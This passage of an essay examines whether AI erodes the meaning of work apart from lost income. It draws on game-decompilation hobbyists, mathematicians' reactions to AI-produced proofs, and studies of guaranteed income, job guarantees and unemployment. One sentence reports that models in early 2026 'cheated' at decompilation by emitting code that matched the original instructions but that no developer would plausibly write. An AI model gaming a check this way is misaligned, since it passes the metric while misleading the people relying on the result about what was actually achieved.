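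Almost nobody was being paid to decompile video games in the first place. Decompiling a game means reconstructing its source code, the version programmers can read, from the finished program. In matching decompilation, the strictest form, the new code has to translate into exactly the same machine instructions as the original. According to Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, speedrunners do this to find glitches that let them finish a game faster, archivists do it to recreate code that might be lost, and other hobbyists simply like the challenge. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

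In 2024, a hobbyist known as Encounter created decomp.dev, a website that tracked how much of each game volunteers had reconstructed in these projects. In October 2026, Encounter announced that the site was closing. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site has only closed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, and it still tracks existing ones, although news reports called this a shutdown.

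Encounter wrote that AI can speed up decompilation considerably when people guide it and review its code. The complaint was that "the community aspect of decompilation" had been broken. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) describes how people copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed little or nothing to the original groups. Others rushed out barely functional PC versions while volunteers were still working on the code. The progress bars had been fun when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but now, Encounter wrote, they had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to make a number go up.

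This is direct evidence that people can lose meaning in an activity without losing income. But it doesn't support O'Brien's claim that the mere existence of a better machine is enough to cause that loss. If volunteers had used AI only in their own projects and by agreement, Encounter's main complaints would not apply. Chess tournaments can exclude computers, but anyone with an AI subscription could enter this race, and the scoreboard couldn't show whether a result had taken a volunteer a month or a machine an afternoon.

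AI could also raise the percentage of a game's code that has been decompiled without adding to anyone's understanding. According to Rétrologie, Encounter recalled that models in early 2026 often cheated by producing code that matched the original instructions but no developer would plausibly have written. Decompilation communities had always presented their work mainly as research into how games work, but people who generated PC versions in a few hours often didn't know how the games worked.

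Chris Lewis, another hobbyist, had a much happier experience. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes how switching to a newer Claude model greatly accelerated Lewis's project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. When he finished, Lewis wrote in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that he was "very pleased" and that the result mattered because people could now read, study and modify the game's code. AI helped him get something he wanted to exist without anyone taking the project away from him.

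Encounter's statement is one administrator's view of a site that tracked hundreds of projects. The administrator acknowledges that the new attention brought some sincere contributors, and doesn't say how many volunteers left. The statement is better evidence of how AI can damage a hobby than of how many people have stopped enjoying their hobbies.

### What mathematicians have said

AI overtook mathematicians unusually suddenly. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, it released another 372 results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as around 17 million lines of Lean, a computer language for checking proofs (Yates,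 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The written draft was 250,000 pages of "slop", according to Cutts (2026) in *AI is turning math into a science*, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

Established professors come closest so far to having a safe income while machines overtake them. One is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". If he does prove one, it will be for his own or other people's enjoyment or edification. He has lost the sense of being needed for this part of his job, and lost income doesn't explain why.

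Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is himself excited about the future of his field, collected his colleagues' reactions in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. A faculty member who works on fluids called the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing". A doctoral student had been stuck on a lemma, a small result needed for a larger one, and wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt. A postdoctoral researcher was considering leaving research.

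Fear about careers probably contributes to some of these reactions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that graduates might be entering a profession "that might not even exist". The audience responded angrily. For the students, lost income and lost meaning were hard to separate.

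Many mathematicians answer that theorems were never the goal. In 1994, William Thurston wrote that the measure of success was whether mathematicians enable people to think more clearly about mathematics. By this standard, the new proofs have so far achieved little. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof, so mathematics is not under threat. This goes too far, because Lean has checked the argument and mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who hoped to be the first to prove it has lost that chance, even if they don't call the code a proof.

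In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao explains why the question seldom came up before. Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, understand the world, train students and create things of beauty. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on all of them. AI can now increase that number without advancing the other goals. Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI. As a young man, he learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers, and he worries that a proof polished by AI could be easy to read but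 hard to learn from.

Outsiders accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts. Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that their biggest prizes went to the people who proved the hardest theorems. But he says experts have known for decades that prizewinning results also bring new understanding. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, accepts the accusation and calls this part of the job. He writes that nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold if someone invented alchemy. He thinks AI's output doesn't make human research meaningless, whether people pursue it for insight, sport or joy, because "value lives in human engagement rather than raw output".

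Braverman is right that a community can decide what to admire. But if a mathematician wanted to be the first to prove something, the community's decision to admire understanding doesn't make them want understanding instead. That mathematician is in Lee Sedol's position and may respond as he did.

Others want to keep machines out, as chess tournaments do. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated results, and some give up AI in their research altogether. Peter Scholze, a prominent member and Fields Medalist, has said he will "die on that hill". The association condemned OpenAI's October release, stating, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson disagrees with the association's position, though he too wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics. Abstaining protects the experience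 of working out a proof unaided, but an AI company can still publish the result first.

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for many years. Her husband, Aaronson, reports that she found the AI's paper nearly unreadable without AI help and its central construction bizarre. She thinks there may be a proof with a more natural construction, so she still had a question she wanted to work on. She also imagines a future that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

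AI will probably get better at explaining proofs too, as Tao expects. Mathematicians would still have to understand a theorem for themselves, and better explanations would help them do so, but they wouldn't help a mathematician who wants to be the one explaining it to everyone else. Understanding can therefore remain a reason to do mathematics even if mathematicians have less and less to teach one another, though the satisfaction would then be closer to a good student's than to a professor's.

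### Which activities keep their meaning?

The best predictor of whether an activity keeps its meaning is what the person wants from it. The table assumes that a machine is clearly better at the activity and that pay is not an issue.

| What the person wants | What a better machine changes | Does the activity keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| To beat other people | Little, if the players can keep machines out | Yes in a chess match, much less in an open race to decompile games |
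| To understand something or improve a skill | It can explain and correct, but can't learn for the person | Usually |
| A result that people need | They can get it without this person | Often not, if being needed was the point |
| To be first | It may get there sooner | No, once it has |

The evidence is strongest for activities people value as contests, because people have kept playing chess in the almost 30 years since a computer beat the world champion. The evidence about understanding comes mostly from what mathematicians said within a few months of an AI advance that shocked them, and people defending their life's work have reason to sound confident. The claim that a machine can take away the meaning of being first needs the least evidence, because only one party can be first.

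Being first has value mainly because other people care about it, and they may come to care less. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Abel's original proof, while Évariste Galois's ideas transformed algebra. But priority still motivates people to do tedious work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide after he had quit academia and founded a start-up. He never wrote out the proof, and he thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write one. If AI systems are used to claim thousands of results, people who would have enjoyed working them out could lose the same incentive.

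Most people want several of these things at once, so O'Brien's argument can be right about part of someone's work and wrong about the rest. The illustrator who draws in the evenings to improve should be able to keep most of what she values, even if a hospital ward no longer needs her pictures. A programmer who builds a tool because she wants to use it may be delighted to have it quickly, as Lewis was with his game. One who enjoys working out how to build it will have to do that without AI.

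Working without AI takes more discipline than playing chess without it, because no referee enforces the choice. The doctoral student could have spent another month on the lemma without asking ChatGPT, and might have learned more. But the student would have known that ChatGPT could give the answer in seconds, and other students would have been finishing their theses in the meantime.

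## Would replacing the income, or protecting the job, make up for the loss?

A government that wanted to help the illustrator could pay her the $20,000 a year she used to earn from drawing, or it could try to keep people like her in work. If she had lost only income, the payment would be enough. Researchers have tested whether money is enough by asking workers how much they would accept to give up their jobs, and by comparing people who received money with people who received work.

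### What would people accept to leave their jobs?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organization More in Common ran it in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. More in Common asked people with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income equal to 60% of their salary. They would receive it regularly whether or not they worked, and would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. It then asked anyone who wouldn't quit for 60% about 70%, and so on up to 120%.

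| Guaranteed income as a share of salary | Workers who would quit |
|---|---|
| 80% | Slightly over half |
| 90% | About 65% |
| 100% | About 75% |
| 120% | 80% |

Jacobs uses these answers to put a price on what people get from work besides pay. The lowest payment a person should accept to leave their job is their salary, plus the value of the job's non-monetary benefits, minus the value of the non-monetary benefits of life without it. Suppose the illustrator values her editors, deadlines and standing at $5,000 a year, and the benefits of a life without clients, including the freedom to draw what she likes, at $9,000. She would quit for $20,000 + $5,000 − $9,000 = $16,000, or 80% of her income.

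People who would leave their jobs for 80% of their salary may still find those jobs meaningful, as long as they expect to like the alternative even more. Most workers would leave for their full salary, which fits Danaher's view that people can find the goods of work elsewhere. The 20% who would refuse even 120% of their salary are the survey's best evidence that money can't replace some jobs.

Jacobs also asked what people consider important in their working lives, and grouped them by the motive they rated highest. A third valued work mainly for its own sake, that is, for purpose, learning and contributing to society. Another 26% valued it mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for community and 17% for status. These shares were similar at all income levels but differed between countries. Pay came first for 38% of Americans and 19% of Danes. The classification somewhat understates the importance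 of pay. About a third of the 6,224 people classified gave their top score to more than one motive, and Jacobs broke these ties in favor of the motive that fewer workers rated so highly, which was rarely pay.

Among workers who accepted some offer to leave their work, Jacobs found that those who valued work for its own sake asked for only about 2% of salary more than those who worked mainly for pay, after adjusting for income, occupation and other differences. This comparison leaves out everyone who refused all the offers, including 23% of the first group and 14% of the second. Counting them raises the gap to about 5% or 6%, or to 10% if they would all have held out for double their salary. On a salary of $60,000, a 2% gap is worth about $1,100 a year and a 6% gap about $3,500.

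Because the gap is small, people's stated motives are a poor guide to who would need more than money. A fifth of the classified workers who refused every offer said they worked mainly for pay, while most people who valued work for its own sake would have taken the money. Many of them may expect to keep what they value after they quit. When Jacobs asked how they would spend their time on a basic income after losing their job, 57% chose volunteering or caregiving, and 46% chose new paid work or starting a business. A guaranteed income could let a historian keep writing history, but a chemist would also need a laboratory.

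Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would also quit for less money, especially if they valued work for its own sake. Gans's model could explain this, since a job that has lost some of its meaning should be easier to give up. But people who expect to lose their jobs anyway have a reason to accept less money to quit while they can, and Jacobs couldn't establish that beliefs about AI caused the difference.

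### Why the answers may mislead

The survey's offer was hypothetical, and people may have refused it for reasons unrelated to meaning. They might expect a raise, doubt that the payments would last, or dislike taking money for nothing. Jacobs found little sign that expected raises explain the refusals. Workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for less money than older workers, and so did people confident of finding an equally good job, compared with those who were less confident.

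The source of the money seems to matter. Pelc, in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, asked 2,455 Americans in January 2022 how willing they would be to stop working in return for a monthly check. Their willingness averaged 6.8 out of 10, but it was about half a point lower when the question named the government as the payer. In a 2023 survey of 3,145 Americans, people were slightly more likely, by 0.24 points out of 10, to say they would stop working after a lottery win than join a government program that paid them the same income for life. Refusing to stop working for pay can therefore partly reflect what people think of government payments.

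Jacobs also asked about leaving work by choice, but an illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator has no choice. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Gabriel (2026) reviews research on people without jobs, including the unemployed, lottery winners, and financially dependent spouses. How they fare depends on whether they chose to leave work, whether they can get its other benefits elsewhere, and how their society treats people who don't work. A worker who would happily sell her job for 80% of her salary might still be miserable if she lost it and received the same amount.

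### Work or cash in a refugee camp

The best experiment on whether money can replace work took place among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 people into three groups. One group got paid work carrying out surveys, another got a weekly cash payment of equal value without working, and the third got neither. Any difference between the first two groups should therefore come from the work.

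Work raised psychosocial wellbeing (mental and social health) substantially more than cash did. Cash alone did not improve wellbeing, even though each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' initial savings. Men accounted for most of the benefit from working. When offered the chance, 66% of workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay.

This is strong evidence that money sometimes fails to replace work, even for very poor people. But the refugees had few other ways to spend their time. Hussam and colleagues explain that regulations barred them from formal work and restricted their movement, which made nearby informal jobs hard to reach. The illustrator could use a guaranteed income to draw, take classes or help at a school. The refugees may have needed a worthwhile activity more than a job, but the trial can't separate the two because no group received an organized, unpaid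 activity.

Much of the benefit seems not to have depended on being paid, since 66% would work for free, though some of them may have hoped that unpaid work would lead to more paid work. The trial also provides little evidence about losing a profession, because the refugees gained a temporary job after a long period with little to do, while an illustrator would be giving up a skill she had spent years learning.

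### Why unemployed people become happier when they retire

The standing that comes with a job is hard to study separately from the work itself, but retirement offers a way. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used surveys that followed the same Germans from 1984 to 2009. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterward as before. People who retired after long-term unemployment became more satisfied, by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That is roughly twice the increase newlyweds experience, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

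Retirement didn't give unemployed people any work, colleagues or daily structure, but others no longer expected them to have a job. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment had hurt them partly because it broke a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should be employed. In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, they add that retirement returned life satisfaction to its level before the last period of unemployment. They therefore attribute most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment to lost identity.

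The other changes in life circumstances that the surveys recorded don't explain the improvement. It was even larger among people whose retirement was outside their control, so people choosing to retire when their lives are improving can't fully explain it. A later chapter, *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (2021), finds that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives but leaves their day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. One would expect this if they were judging themselves by a norm they had failed to meet. But retirement also frees people from looking for work and being turned down, and relief at that could explain some of the improvement.

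If Hetschko and colleagues are right, the way a government presents a payment could affect how much good it does. A displaced illustrator might feel better on $20,000 a year if her neighbors thought of it as a pension rather than unemployment benefit. But people can't easily see a 35-year-old as retired while most others her age go to work, so governments alone may be unable to change how people see the payment.

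Average satisfaction among people who retire from jobs can also hide large losses. If eight retirees each gained a quarter of a point of satisfaction and two each lost a full point, the average wouldn't change. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, cites evidence that some retirees do suffer such losses. In a Swedish study, depressive symptoms were more common among retirees who had based their self-esteem on their performance at work. A study of more than 3,000 Chinese retirees found more depression among former leaders of state work units than among their peers, though staying socially engaged partly protected them. These studies compare retirees with one another, so they can't prove that leaving work caused the depression, but they suggest that accomplished professionals may cope worse than the German average implies.

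### What have guaranteed-income trials found?

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu argues that governments can replace the income from a job more easily than the happiness and meaning it provides. She cites a large American trial by Sarah Miller and colleagues, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Recipients were less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. But in a smaller German trial, which paid €1,200 a month for three years, recipients became more satisfied with their lives and worked about as many hours as the comparison group.

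Neither trial tested what happens when a payment replaces a skilled job, because most recipients could add the money to their wages. The sums were also too small to replace a professional's income. Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). That is about $15,600 a year, less than a fifth of an $80,000 programming salary. A programmer living on such a payment might be unhappy because she had to sell her house, even if she didn't miss programming at all.

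Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts is closer to the illustrator's situation, because it paid artists without buying their work. Starting in 2022, the government gave 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week (€16,900 a year). It chose them at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and compared them with applicants who missed out. In the first six months, recipients spent about half a working day a week more on their art than the comparison group, and they were less likely to report depression or anxiety. A government-commissioned evaluation published in 2025 found that recipients' income from art rose by more than €500 a month, while their income from other work fell by about €280. The pilot ended in early 2026, and the government announced a permanent successor with 2,000 places at the same weekly rate.

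The Irish results are good evidence that a lack of money keeps artists from doing work they care about. They also fit Gheaus and Herzog's point that excellence takes time. An illustrator who now draws in the evenings after a day at the library could probably recover some of her lost drawing time with a payment like this.

But the pilot didn't show how artists fare without buyers. The recipients sold more art, perhaps because they had more time to make and promote it, and some of the improvement in their wellbeing may have come from those sales. If clients had been replacing them with software, the payment would still have given them time, but not readers or editors. The recipients had also applied because they wanted to keep making art. Someone who no longer sees the point of drawing might use the money to do something else. The payment would then replace her income without restoring the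 meaning she found in drawing.

### Would people rather have a guaranteed job?

A job guarantee offers publicly funded work to anyone who can't find a job. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, 52% said they would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs, and 39% preferred guaranteed income. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (Ramamurti) reports that Americans also favor guaranteed work over a basic income when asked what should happen if people lose their jobs.

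Different questions may explain why these polls seem to contradict Jacobs's finding that about 75% of workers would quit if offered their full salary. Jacobs offered people a specific income tied to what they already earned, while the international survey asked what kind of world they wanted. Someone could gladly accept a private offer of $60,000 a year and still doubt that a government would pay everyone that much for decades. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher whom Perrigo interviewed, thinks people trust their ability to get ahead through work more than they trust the AI economy to provide a stable income. So people may prefer jobs partly because they see income from work as safer.

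In *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, Lehner (2026) conducted a representative telephone survey asking unemployed Austrians about guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs. He randomly varied the monthly payment between €1,000 (the average unemployment benefit), €1,500 (a low wage) and €2,000 (which he calls a living wage). Most respondents supported both policies, but guaranteed jobs were more popular at every payment level, and hardly anyone supported guaranteed income while opposing guaranteed jobs. The survey's design slightly favored jobs, because the guaranteed income would have replaced existing benefits and the jobs would not.

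Higher pay increased support for both policies. Willingness to take a guaranteed job rose most between €1,000 and €1,500, when the wage rose above the benefits people could get without working. If they had wanted a job only for its purpose and company, €1,000 should have attracted nearly as many people as €1,500. Many respondents want both money and work, and don't seem to treat one as a substitute for the other.

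Policy researchers have often put income first. *Economic Policy for AGI*, which Jacobs wrote with the economist Alex Imas, assesses 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, a payment to people on low incomes that shrinks as they earn more. This is consistent with Jacobs's survey, which concludes that income support may be necessary but not sufficient. A job guarantee also has limits for professionals. It could give the illustrator a wage, colleagues and a reason to get up, but if the job were in park maintenance, she still wouldn't be working as an illustrator.

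### Can people be proud of a protected job?

A government could restrict the use of AI to preserve her actual profession. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self‑Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that this would not preserve people's self-esteem, which they define as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages. They describe four ways people get it from work. A janitor can be proud of supporting a family, a novelist of impressing an old friend, Sherlock Holmes of solving problems he is uniquely suited to solve, and a doctor of saving lives.

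Cordasco and Véliz consider two ways to protect these sources of pride. Stopping AI development would mean giving up technology that could relieve suffering, and they doubt that rival countries would agree to it. Developing AI but keeping it out of certain jobs is more practical. But the people in those jobs would know that a machine could easily outperform them, and that they still counted as contributors only because of a policy. Cordasco and Véliz think this knowledge would undermine the workers' pride.

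Cordasco and Véliz argue that it isn't enough for workers to reply that they had still done the job, or to come to believe that they were needed. They accept that people are good at deceiving themselves, but hold that self-esteem must be grounded in reality to be valuable in itself. Wolf makes a similar point about the contented Sisyphus.

The hospital translator's work is worth $100 an hour to the hospital, and suppose his contract pays him $50. Software could do a version worth $90 for $25. The hospital would gain $65 an hour by using it, so without a ban on the software, it would pay him at most $35. The ban therefore supports $15 of his hourly pay, while the other $35 reflects what his work is worth even with the software available. Jobs can depend on protection to different degrees, and he has reason to be proud of supporting his family with at least some of his wage.

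His pride in helping patients is more vulnerable. Banning the software would raise his attributable contribution back to $80, because without him patients would have only the nurse's hurried $20 version. But most of that contribution exists only because the law denies patients a good alternative. Firefighters would be needed more often if their union got sprinklers banned, but they could hardly take pride in the extra rescues. Cordasco and Véliz are most convincing about this kind of pride.

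Cordasco and Véliz are less convincing about pride in skill. Chess tournaments ban computers, and no professional could win without that ban, yet a world champion can be proud of the title. Cordasco and Véliz recommend a life of play, and of excellence in work alongside machines, as other sources of self-esteem. If people can take pride in playing well when machines play better, the translator should be able to take pride in an elegant sentence. They could answer that a protected translator is supposed to be useful, while nobody pretends a chess game is necessary.

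The reason for protecting a job matters too. Many orchestras depend on public money, and their players can be proud of their work because the public wants to hear them. They would have less reason for pride if the city paid them only out of pity, even if they played just as well. A hospital might insist on a human translator because patients want someone who can notice that they are frightened. That policy would protect the translator's job for the patients' sake, and he could know why his job existed without feeling useless.

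There is also some evidence from people who know that a policy created their jobs. Austria's Marienthal job guarantee offers work to long-term unemployed people. An evaluation by Kasy and Lehner found that participants gained income and security, as well as more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Knowing that a policy created their jobs evidently didn't deprive them of these benefits. But they had been unemployed, and the program didn't depend on keeping a better machine out of their jobs. The hospital translator would compare his protected job with the one he had before, when patients had no good alternative to him.

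## Why are the two losses so often treated as one?

People tend to discuss lost income and lost meaning as one loss, even though money can replace some of what a job provides and a protected job can replace some of the rest. Some of their reasons are mistaken, but there are also real connections between earning from a skill and finding it worthwhile. Some people also benefit from blurring the two losses.

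### Losing both on the same day

Suppose a studio replaces its ten illustrators with an image generator. A month later, all ten are short of money and see no point in drawing. Money worries may have spoiled drawing for them, or the image generator may have, or they may miss working together. They lost their pay, their work and their colleagues on the same day, so the timing fits each explanation equally well. It doesn't show that losing their pay took away their sense of purpose, though this may have happened to some of them.

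Researchers have the same difficulty with whole towns. Susskind recounts how Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had no one in work. People borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and men without work walked more slowly in the street. The villagers had more time to read, so poverty doesn't obviously explain why they read less. But they had lost their wages, workmates and daily routine all at once.

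Many later studies have adjusted for the drop in income and still found that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives. Susskind warns that many studies of work and meaning use unrepresentative samples or read too much into correlations. If the finding holds, though, a layoff does harm that lost pay doesn't explain, and that is a reason to count the two losses separately.

### One word and one question for two things

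The word "value" can mean price or worth, which makes it easy to build a bad argument. Someone might say that AI has destroyed the value of illustration, that nobody should spend years on something without value, and that nobody should therefore spend years learning to illustrate. The first claim may be true if "value" means the price of a drawing, but the second is plausible only if it means worth.

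Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) contains a milder example. Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, found that 84% of American creative professionals were optimistic about the direction of their careers, while only 50% were excited about AI. Adobe concluded that they still have "confidence in the value of what they do". But a designer who expects rising fees for work she now finds dull would also be optimistic about her career.

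Survey questions can hide the difference too. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people to think about the next 20 years and answer "what impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have on" several things, including "How people do their jobs". The answers ranged from "very positive" to "very negative". A translator who expects to earn half as much for more interesting work and one who expects the same pay for duller work could both reasonably answer "somewhat negative". Pew asked separately whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, but not whether it would make jobs more or less meaningful.

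Surveys of creative workers often don't separate lost income from lost meaning. In a 2026 survey by the trade magazine Creative Boom, 10% of respondents called AI's overall effect on their industry positive, 28% called it negative and 58% called it mixed. A "mixed" answer could come from someone with better pay and worse work, or the reverse. *A survey from Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com* was designed to discover how AI is affecting writers' "day-to-day work and livelihoods", which combines the two in a single question.

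More specific survey questions help separate the two losses. In a survey of the creative industries by Queen Mary University of London, over half of respondents reported declines in job security, in financial compensation and in how others value their work, while 62% saw no effect on flexibility. An illustrator could still take "how work is valued by others" to mean her fees or her reputation.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers even when the questions are only about money. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. About 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54% said it had reduced their income. Jiang and colleagues recruited most of the artists through social media and acknowledge that people with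 strong negative views may have been more likely to take part. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to artists in general, but the recruitment method doesn't explain why the same people answered the two questions so differently.

### How pay makes practice possible

Losing income can also cause a loss of meaning, because serious practice takes time, training and equipment. If the illustrator spends 25 hours on a drawing nobody buys when she could have worked shifts at the library, she gives up $400 in wages. Forty such drawings a year would cost her $16,000, plus paper, software and lessons. If she can't afford that, she will draw less and probably improve more slowly.

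This connection is real, but it depends on her total income, which doesn't have to come from drawing. An inheritance, a spouse's salary or a payment like the one Ireland made to artists would buy the same hours. The connection also matters more in some fields than in others. A poet can keep writing with just a pencil, while a documentary photographer needs cameras, travel and weeks away from any other job.

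People without another source of money are therefore the most likely to lose both income and meaning. In *The Trouble with Passion*, the sociologist Erin Cech argues that following a passion presumes a middle-class safety net, and that young people from working-class families face a penalty for trying it without one. According to Stanford University, most of the college students Cech interviewed put passion ahead of financial and job security when choosing a major or looking for work, and some took unpaid internships or less stable jobs. If AI removes the small commissions that used to support beginners, a student whose parents pay the rent can keep practicing for years longer than one who has to pay it herself.

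Disabled artists may have fewer alternatives as well. Jiang and colleagues report that about a quarter of the artists who told them whether they were disabled said they were, and suggest that art may be more accessible than a salaried in-person job. An illustrator who can't work at a library may have no wage to replace her commissions, and so no way to pay for the hours she spends drawing.

Many crafts also depend on junior jobs for training. Suppose a studio pays a beginner $20 an hour to draw backgrounds worth $20, while a senior artist corrects her mistakes. She gets her training almost free. If software can then produce the same backgrounds for $1, the studio would be paying $19 an hour to train someone who might then leave for a rival. It will probably stop hiring beginners, and some people who would have loved the craft will never get the chance to learn it well.

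American payroll records show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, which fits this account, but they don't show how many people failed to learn a skill as a result. The connection is strongest where beginners need an employer's equipment, patients or clients. Nobody can learn to run a clinical trial at home, but illustrators can learn a lot from classes, books and even AI. Beginners who do get a job may also learn less if AI does the difficult parts. A young respondent told Adobe that AI often skips the mistakes "where most of my growth happens".

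Being paid is also part of what makes someone a professional, so losing income can take away that identity by definition. But the definition is flexible. Jiang and colleagues accepted anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had ever earned money from visual art. The illustrator would still qualify after years at the library, though she might no longer think of herself as a professional. This connection between the two losses is real but narrow, because it concerns her status as a professional rather than what she gets from drawing.

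### Three statements about AI

Published statements about AI often move from one loss to the other without giving a reason. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues how demoralizing it was to see younger artists "giving up because they don't see a future in art". A future in art most naturally means a career. In the next sentence, the illustrator moved from income to meaning, describing these artists as "abandoning their creative passions because of AI". This assumes that people who can't make a career of art will stop making it. That is plausible for a teenager deciding whether to pay for four years of art school, but less so for one who already draws every evening for fun.

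The philosopher Matthew Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, describes a common complaint that developers' unpaid use of artists' images "threatens the artist's livelihood and endangers art as an institution". The complaint moves from artists' income to art itself without explaining how one affects the other. MacIntyre's view that practices need money to survive could explain the connection, since an art school without paying students will close. But the threat to art would then depend on how many artists lose their living and whether anyone else pays for teaching. Silk later separates the two issues by imagining a world where fewer people make a living as artists and more people make art for themselves, and asking why that must be worse for art.

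In *I run an organization dedicated to collective grieving*, Brad Wolfe (2026) lists questions that trouble employees, ending with "Will my function become obsolete?" An employee whose function becomes obsolete could lose a salary, a sense of purpose or both. In the next sentence, Wolfe describes the grief behind such questions as "a mourning of lost professional identities, eroded trust, and envisioned career paths". By calling it mourning, he moves from a question about jobs to one about identity. Career paths involve income indirectly, but none of these losses is plainly about pay. An employee who mainly fears missing a mortgage payment would probably not call that fear mourning.

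### Who benefits from mixing pay and passion?

A translator who objects to machine translation could say that she wants to keep earning $50 an hour, or that the machine insults the dignity of her profession. She may expect more sympathy for the second complaint. The evidence that workers choose their words this way is indirect. Mijeong Kwon, a management researcher interviewed by Rice Business, says that working for outside rewards often carries a stigma, even when the reason is as admirable as supporting a family. A translator may also appeal to dignity because she means it, even if that argument wins her more sympathy.

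There is better evidence that people hold back from talking about money when work is supposed to be meaningful. *Pay suppression in social impact contexts* (Hussain, Pitesa and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of what happens when employers emphasize the good their work does. *Framing jobs as for the greater good suppresses pay demands* (Reynolds, 2023) describes one in which 392 people imagined a job offer. The odds that they would ask for a higher salary were 32% lower if they had read about an organization's mission to improve the world, though this result was only marginally significant. If half of those who hadn't read about the mission would have asked, about 40% of those who had would have done so. In another study, 835 people took the role of a teacher applying for jobs. Those who saw a video about a socially conscious employer were again less likely to negotiate, and they asked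 for less when they did.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that candidates partly censor themselves because they think asking for money would break an unspoken rule about caring for the work itself. Low pay in a meaningful job may therefore sometimes come partly from embarrassment, rather than being entirely a compensating wage difference that the worker has willingly accepted.

Employers can benefit from the belief that passionate people need less. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, tested whether people find it more acceptable to treat a worker badly if the worker loves the job. They ran eight studies with more than 2,400 participants, including students and managers, according to a Duke University press release, *Love your job?* (2019). In one, participants read about an artist whose boss demanded things far beyond the job description,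 such as cleaning the office bathroom or cutting short a day in the park with family. Participants considered these demands more legitimate if they had read that the artist was strongly passionate about the work.

In another study, participants thought it more legitimate to exploit artists and social workers than store clerks and bill collectors. People also made the reverse inference, from mistreatment to passion. Those who read about a doctoral student whose adviser was verbally abusive and set unreasonable deadlines judged the student more passionate than those who read about a well-treated student did.

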